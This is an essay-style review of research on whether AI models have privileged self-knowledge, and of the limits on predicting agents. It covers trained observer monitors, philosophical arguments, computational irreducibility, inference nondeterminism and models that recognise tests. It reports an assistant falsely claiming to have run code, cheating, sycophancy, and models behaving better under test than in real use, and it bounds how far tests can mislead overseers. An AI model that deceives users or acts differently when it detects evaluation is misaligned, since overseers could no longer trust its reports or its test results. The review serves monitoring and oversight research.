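These differences are large, but the two trained outsiders' scores are suspiciously low. They did little better than chance at spotting false claims to be human or to have run code, although those claims appear in the transcript. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no special training, scored 0.995 on the same task, slightly above the observer. Its average over all five tasks was 0.828, well above both trained outsiders. Lack of access to Qwen's internal states therefore can't be the only reason the trained outsiders did poorly.

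The outsiders also differed from Qwen in their design and original training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. Before any of this training, Qwen scored 0.776 when the researchers asked the assistant about its behaviour, which was already higher than the outsiders scored after training. The study covers only one target model, and the test for cheating contains just 40 cases.

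The first and last tasks in the table are better evidence for a real advantage, because they require predicting what the assistant *would* have done under other conditions, which is not in the transcript. A monitor with Qwen's weights could work this out by something like self-simulation. The observer's lead over existing monitoring methods, including GLM-5.3, was also largest on these two tasks.

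### Better in the third person

The researchers also gave the assistant similar training, so that it answered questions about its own behaviour as "I". This version scored 0.877, while the observer, which spoke of "the assistant", scored 0.907. If first-person access were responsible for the observer's success, one might have expected the first-person version to score higher.

A likely reason is that ordinary training gives the assistant aims besides accuracy about itself. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer identified it as false. Honesty training raised the assistant's score from 0.776 to 0.864 without teaching it anything specific about its own behaviour, which supports this explanation. However, the gap between the two roles is fairly small, and the observer had a short extra round of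 training on the answer format.

The observer did not outperform the other monitors in every comparison. When it could reason before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. In a separate test, monitors had to predict features of a response before the assistant wrote it. A decoder that read the assistant's activations was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* leaves open whether the observer is introspecting or has just learned a good model of the assistant's behaviour.

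### Why the results conflict

The studies are about very different things. A model can predict a short answer by working it out internally, but this method fails for long answers and doesn't help with a setting like temperature that the network never receives. Details seem to matter even within the same topic. The observer was much better than Binder's models at predicting whether those models would give in to a user's opinion.

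The choice of outsider matters at least as much. The observer looks far better than the two trained outsiders, somewhat better than GLM-5.3, and no better than GLM-5.3 when both can reason first. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access, since their outsider predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself. A fairer test would combine Binder's training with the near-twin models that Song, Mahowald and Hu used, training both twins on the same facts about one of them.

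It is also unclear what counts as an outsider. The observer that scored 0.907 was a copy of Qwen, modified by training, that judged the original model's conversations. Anyone with Qwen's weights could train the same observer and get the same score.

Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as a process that reveals an AI's internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Running a copy takes as much computation as running the original, so by this definition a model can't introspect if the third party has its weights. But the definition also requires that the third party have no "special knowledge of the situation", and it is unclear whether having the weights counts. It seems simplest to accept that privileged access depends on who the outsider is. A commercial model may have it relative to its users, who see only the conversation,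 but lack it relative to the company that runs it.

None of these tests could reveal knowledge that an observer cannot learn, because researchers must check the model's report against a correct answer obtained from outside. Binder and colleagues got this answer by running the model and recording its answers, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated the weights from choices.

Self-reports may still save a lot of work. To find out whether the assistant had given in to a user's opinion, the oversight researchers sampled 15 answers without the opinion and five with it. The observer judged this after reading one conversation.

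These studies all test models rather than individual agents, but two agents that share a model may have very different memories. An agent that has worked in an office for a year may be able to report things about itself that a fresh copy of its model could not. An observer could remove this advantage only by copying the agent's memory and context as well as its weights, as Alisch and colleagues did when they questioned frozen copies of their agents. The copy could then report anything the original could, until the original had new experiences.

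## Are there limits that no amount of observation would remove?

An observer with an exact copy of an agent, including its memory and context, can question the copy as often as they like and run it forward to see what it does. Some philosophers and scientists give reasons to think that the observer still could not find out everything about the agent. The agent might have experiences that only it can know, or a past too long for anyone to learn. Its decisions might take too much computation to predict, or it might react to being predicted.

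### What it is like to be the agent

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) argues that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which works like none of our senses. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this tells us only what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat. The argument continues roughly as follows:

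1. To form an idea of an experience, we have to take up the point of view of whoever has it, at least partly.
2. Science makes progress by moving away from particular points of view. A Martian who can't see could still understand lightning, because creatures with very different senses can study the same physical event.
3. Moving away from the bat's point of view takes us further from its experience, so this kind of progress doesn't help us understand what the experience is like.

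Nagel allows that one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. If artificial agents have experiences, the observer best placed to understand them might therefore be another agent of the same design.

Nagel leaves open the possibility that experience is physical. Someone who locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly weeks later has reason to think the caterpillar became the butterfly, without any idea how. Nagel thinks we may be in a similar position with the mind and the brain. He ends by proposing a new way of describing experience that doesn't rely on imagination. It might explain something of sight to a person blind from birth, though it would leave something out.

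### An agent that is uncertain about its own needs

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe a simple agent that they think could have feelings. It has to meet three needs to "survive" in a virtual world. At each moment it prioritises the need it infers is most pressing and chooses the actions it expects to meet that need.

The agent has no direct access to its needs. A separate program simulates its body and surroundings, and passes it a limited set of observations at each step. The agent sends back only an action. The observations and actions form a Markov blanket, a boundary that carries all the influence between the inside of a system and everything else. In symbols,

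P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

An observer who knows what has crossed the boundary learns nothing more about the agent's beliefs by looking at the world outside it. That outside world includes the agent's own body, so the agent can be wrong about whether it is "hungry".

Solms and colleagues discuss the place-preference test, which researchers use on animals. An animal that returns to a place where it found food may be following instinct. But zebrafish also return to places where they received drugs with no nutritional value, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish liked how the drug felt. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, the invited experts chose this test as the most compelling.

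Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass. Suppose certain signals have reliably accompanied the satisfaction of a need, and then continue when the need is no longer being met. The agent would wrongly infer that the place was still good for it, and would keep returning until the unmet need became too great. They have given reasons for expecting this behaviour but have not yet reported it.

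Solms and colleagues also don't think that passing the test would settle the matter, because an unfeeling program with a faulty sensor could pass too. They base their case on the agent's mechanism. Seen from the outside, the agent is deterministic and its program runs the same way every time someone starts it, but the agent itself has to act while uncertain about its body and the world. They argue that its feelings would consist of changes in this uncertainty, and that it could even have a sense of choosing freely.

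Nagel's argument casts doubt on whether such uncertainty would be felt, because he holds that no account of what a state does can guarantee that there is something it is like to be in it. Solms and colleagues reply that feelings differ from perception in this respect, and doubt that the function of feeling could be carried out without anything being felt.

### Does a gap about feeling leave a gap about behaviour?

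Even if Nagel is right, the uncertainty in this example is the agent's, not the observer's. An engineer can read the variables on both sides of the Markov blanket, including the true level of each need and the agent's estimate of it. The engineer therefore knows more about the agent's "hunger" than the agent does, except perhaps what it feels like.

A much simpler agent returns to a blue corner as long as at least half of its visits there have met its need. After ten good visits, the experimenters remove the benefit. The agent gives up after 11 useless visits, when only 10 of its 21 visits have met its need. A copy that had made only two good visits would give up after three useless ones. An observer who knows the rule and the two records can predict both results and explain the difference, without knowing whether being in the blue corner feels like anything to the agent.

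Each step of a computer program follows from the stored numbers and the instructions, so an engineer can explain an agent's behaviour without mentioning feelings. Nagel accepts that conscious states cause behaviour, so this explanation may leave out a cause. If the agent's feelings are part of the physical process, the engineer's account already includes them, although it doesn't reveal what they are like to have. If they are something extra, they could affect behaviour only by making the computer depart from its program, which would look like a hardware fault.

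Nagel's argument therefore gives us no reason to expect a gap in predicting behaviour or finding its causes, but it does affect interpretation. An observer who says the agent goes back "because it enjoys the corner" may never know whether this is literally true or just a convenient summary.

### Countless experiences

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give a different reason for doubt, which is that nobody can know an agent's whole history or foresee everything it will experience. They borrow the term "indeterminate determinability" from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. On this view, we would have to follow a person through their whole life to grasp fully what drives them.

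Lacking a record of an agent's past doesn't prevent an observer from predicting its behaviour if the observer can copy the agent's state, because the past affects future behaviour only through that state.

Failing to predict an agent's future behaviour is a different problem. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe a simulated town, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, whose residents are language-model agents that plan each day in advance. One resident, Isabella Rodriguez, invited nine others to a Valentine's party, and three of them invited more residents. Those who accepted changed their plans.

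Someone who had copied only one guest's state that morning could not have predicted the party. They could still have worked out how the guest would probably respond to an invitation, so they lacked information about Isabella. An observer who had copied the whole town could have simulated what happened next, including the invitations. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil themselves say that a simulated environment fixes the effects of every possible action in advance.

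An agent that works on the open internet meets people and events that nobody can reproduce. This is a serious limit in practice, but it applies equally to a thermostat, whose behaviour next March depends on the weather. It doesn't show that anything about the agent itself is impossible to learn by observation.

A limit holds in principle only if it would remain for someone who knew the agent's state, rules and surroundings completely. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) separate the question of whether a universe is deterministic from the question of whether an observer within it could predict its future. A universe is deterministic if its laws and its state at one time fix everything that happens later. An imaginary observer *outside* such a universe could predict all of it, but an observer *inside* it might not be able to.

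Some of the insider's difficulties are practical. No instrument measures with infinite precision, and no memory can hold a number with infinitely many digits. These two problems mostly don't arise with an artificial agent's weights and memories, which are finite lists of digits that a computer can copy exactly. They still apply to physical things that have to be measured, such as a robot's wheels and the floor under them.

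### Behaviour with no shortcut

An observer may know an agent's state and rules without knowing what they lead to. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If the learner that moves its estimate halfway towards each payoff starts at 0.5 and then receives n payoffs of 1, its estimate is

1 − ½ × (½)ⁿ

so we can find its thousandth value without working out the first 999. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that a system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to go through all the steps before.

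*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes a related argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Any general method for predicting what decision-makers will decide within a time limit must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. If a method always finished sooner, someone could build an agent that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong.

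This rules out a quick method that works for every possible agent, but an observer may still be able to predict a particular one, and Lloyd accepts that some decision-makers are always predictable. The limit also applies to the number of computation steps, not the time they take, so an observer with a computer twice as fast as the agent's can go through the same steps in half the time.

An observer often doesn't need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied 256 simple cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a rule that describes the blocks without the details inside them. They found one for 240 of the 256.

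In one of these, called rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The pattern looks random, but long runs of 1s lose a cell at each end at every step, and a run of three or more can come only from a longer run shrinking in this way. We can therefore tell at once that a run of 101 will shrink to 3 after 49 steps, whatever the surrounding cells are.

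But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew only one of the 256 rules to be irreducible, rule 110, and the fully predictable feature they found in it is trivial, namely that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. An irreducible system can have predictable features, but they may not be the ones we care about.

Krumm and Müller suspect that accurate prediction usually requires something close to a copy of the agent. In their example, John makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup because he has been thinking of his late Canadian wife. Scientists scanned him and his flat overnight, and a computer correctly works out what he will make. Krumm and Müller argue that the question of free will depends on whether the computer's calculation had to include something that corresponds to John's thoughts of his wife, not on whether it finishes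 before breakfast.

They conjecture that, for most processes, any universal computer that reproduces the results has to go through the original steps in some form. They have not been able to prove it. If the conjecture is true, prediction requires more computation, but explanation becomes easier because a successful simulation would contain the causes of the decision. The scientists could delete the memory of John's wife from the simulation and see what he cooks.

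### Running a copy

An engineer can study an artificial agent through a copy of it, which isn't possible with a person. This works as long as the copy and the original don't diverge.

The most obvious limit is sampling, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the random numbers come from a recorded seed, an observer can reproduce the choices by running a copy of the model with the same seed. If they come from physical noise, the observer can predict only probabilities. When an agent chooses A 70% of the time, an observer can't predict its choices correctly more than 70% of the time on average, though running 1,000 copies would give an estimate of that 70% to within about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error).

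Copies can also diverge with sampling switched off, when the model always picks the word with the highest score. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 0.4 to 100 four times, because each 100.4 would round back to 100. If it added the four small numbers first, it would get 1.6, and the total would be 101.6, which rounds to 102. If this total were one word's score and another word scored 101, the order of addition would determine which word the model picked.

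The order the software uses may depend on how many requests it is processing together (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and then in a batch of eight identical prompts. The two outputs first differed at the 58th token (a word or part of a word). In batches of 32 and 128, the output was the same as when the prompt ran alone. A single prompt can't show how often batching changes the output.

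Changing how the computer stores numbers has a larger effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware, using six fairly small models and three benchmarks. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs in the two formats.

One changed word matters because everything that follows depends on it. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing between two copies of an agent, the copies would have a 37% chance of writing the same 1,000 tokens, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing the same 10,000. Agents often write far more than 10,000 tokens while working on a task.

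*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of software problems. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed quite different strategies. Runs varied measurably even without sampling.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports a similar result for an expense-reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, and Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. But Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs, so any one of its runs would have been a good guide to the others.

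Engineers can remove much of this variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that a graphics processor gives exactly the same answer when it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data. The main problem, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), is that the number of requests in each batch varies with the load on the server. Thinking Machines has published code that makes the result independent of the batch, and demonstrated it on Qwen3-8B. Storing numbers with 32 bits also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found almost no variation across 12 hardware and batch settings when models used this format.

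These are limits of record-keeping and engineering, but they can still make an explanation unsatisfying. An agent may have taken one approach rather than another because two words were almost equally likely and several other users happened to send requests to the same server at that moment.

A changing environment is harder to deal with. The observer can give a copy the inputs that the original received, but once the copy acts differently, the log no longer shows how the environment would respond. Letting the copy act in the real world could interfere with the original, for example by deleting a file the original needs. If the environment includes people, the observer also cannot return them to an earlier state.

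### Predictions that defeat themselves

The observer's own actions can also affect the agent. Rummens and Cuypers consider a system that learns what an observer has predicted and always does the opposite. Suppose it has to choose between 0 and 1. Let P be the announced prediction and A the action:

- The prediction is correct if P = A.
- The system is built so that A = not-P.
- A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible.

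An observer can't correctly announce what a system will choose if the system chooses 1 whenever the observer announces 0, and 0 whenever the observer announces 1. Rummens and Cuypers stress that this has nothing to do with free will, because anyone can program a computer to behave this way. More information or a faster computer wouldn't help the observer. If the observer always announces 0 when in doubt, everyone, including the observer, can work out that the system will choose 1, but the observer can't announce this without making it false.

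If a system learns what an observer has predicted and always does the opposite, no amount of observation will let the observer predict it correctly. This limit is real in principle but narrow. Keeping the prediction secret removes it, unless the system can work out the prediction for itself, as in a case imagined by the philosopher Michael Scriven, where the system has the same information and predictive ability as the observer. The limit also applies only to prediction. Such a system is among the easiest to explain, because one line of code accounts for everything it does.

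Announcing a probability may also help. Suppose an agent chooses A with probability 0.8 − 0.6p after being told that this probability is p. The higher the announced probability, the less likely the agent is to choose A, but announcing p = 0.5 is correct because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Every announcement would still be wrong for an agent that always chooses A when p is below 0.5 and B otherwise.

An agent that always does what the observer announces it will do causes the opposite problem. Every prediction comes true, so the observer cannot tell from this success what the agent would have done without the announcement. Something similar could happen with a language-model agent, because any text in its context, including a prediction, can influence its next action.

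Rummens and Cuypers note that we can usually ignore the effects of our own predictions. Calculating Jupiter's orbit has a gravitational effect on Jupiter, but a negligible one. Completely separating the observer from the system would require what the philosopher Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information reach the observer but let nothing pass back. They say no such membrane can physically exist. For software, a frozen copy comes close, because questioning the copy leaves the original's memory unchanged.

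### Agents that recognise a test

A copy may still behave differently from the original if it can tell that someone is testing it. Recent language models can sometimes tell, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in real use.

How far this can mislead an observer depends on how well the agent can tell tests from real use. Suppose that half of all cases are tests, and that the best possible method of spotting them from the agent's input is right a certain share of the time. Then, for any action,

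largest possible difference between tests and real use = 2 × share right − 1

If the best method for telling tests from real use is right 60% of the time, an agent that cheats in 5% of tests can cheat in at most 25% of real cases. If the method is right 95% of the time, the two rates could differ by up to 90 percentage points, and the tests would give almost no information about real use. If it is no better than guessing, the two rates are the same.

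The observer can only estimate the share of tests that the model can recognise. Asking the model to sort tests from real cases gives a minimum, because it may recognise more tests than its answers show. The observer can then make the tests more realistic and check whether the model's accuracy falls.

The most realistic test restores a copy of the agent as it was just before a real decision and gives it exactly the input the original received. The copy has no way to detect that it is a copy, because its state and input are the same as the original's. This advantage lasts only until the copy acts and someone has to simulate the world's response. The test also can't be used for situations that have never occurred, such as an agent's first chance to do something irreversible.
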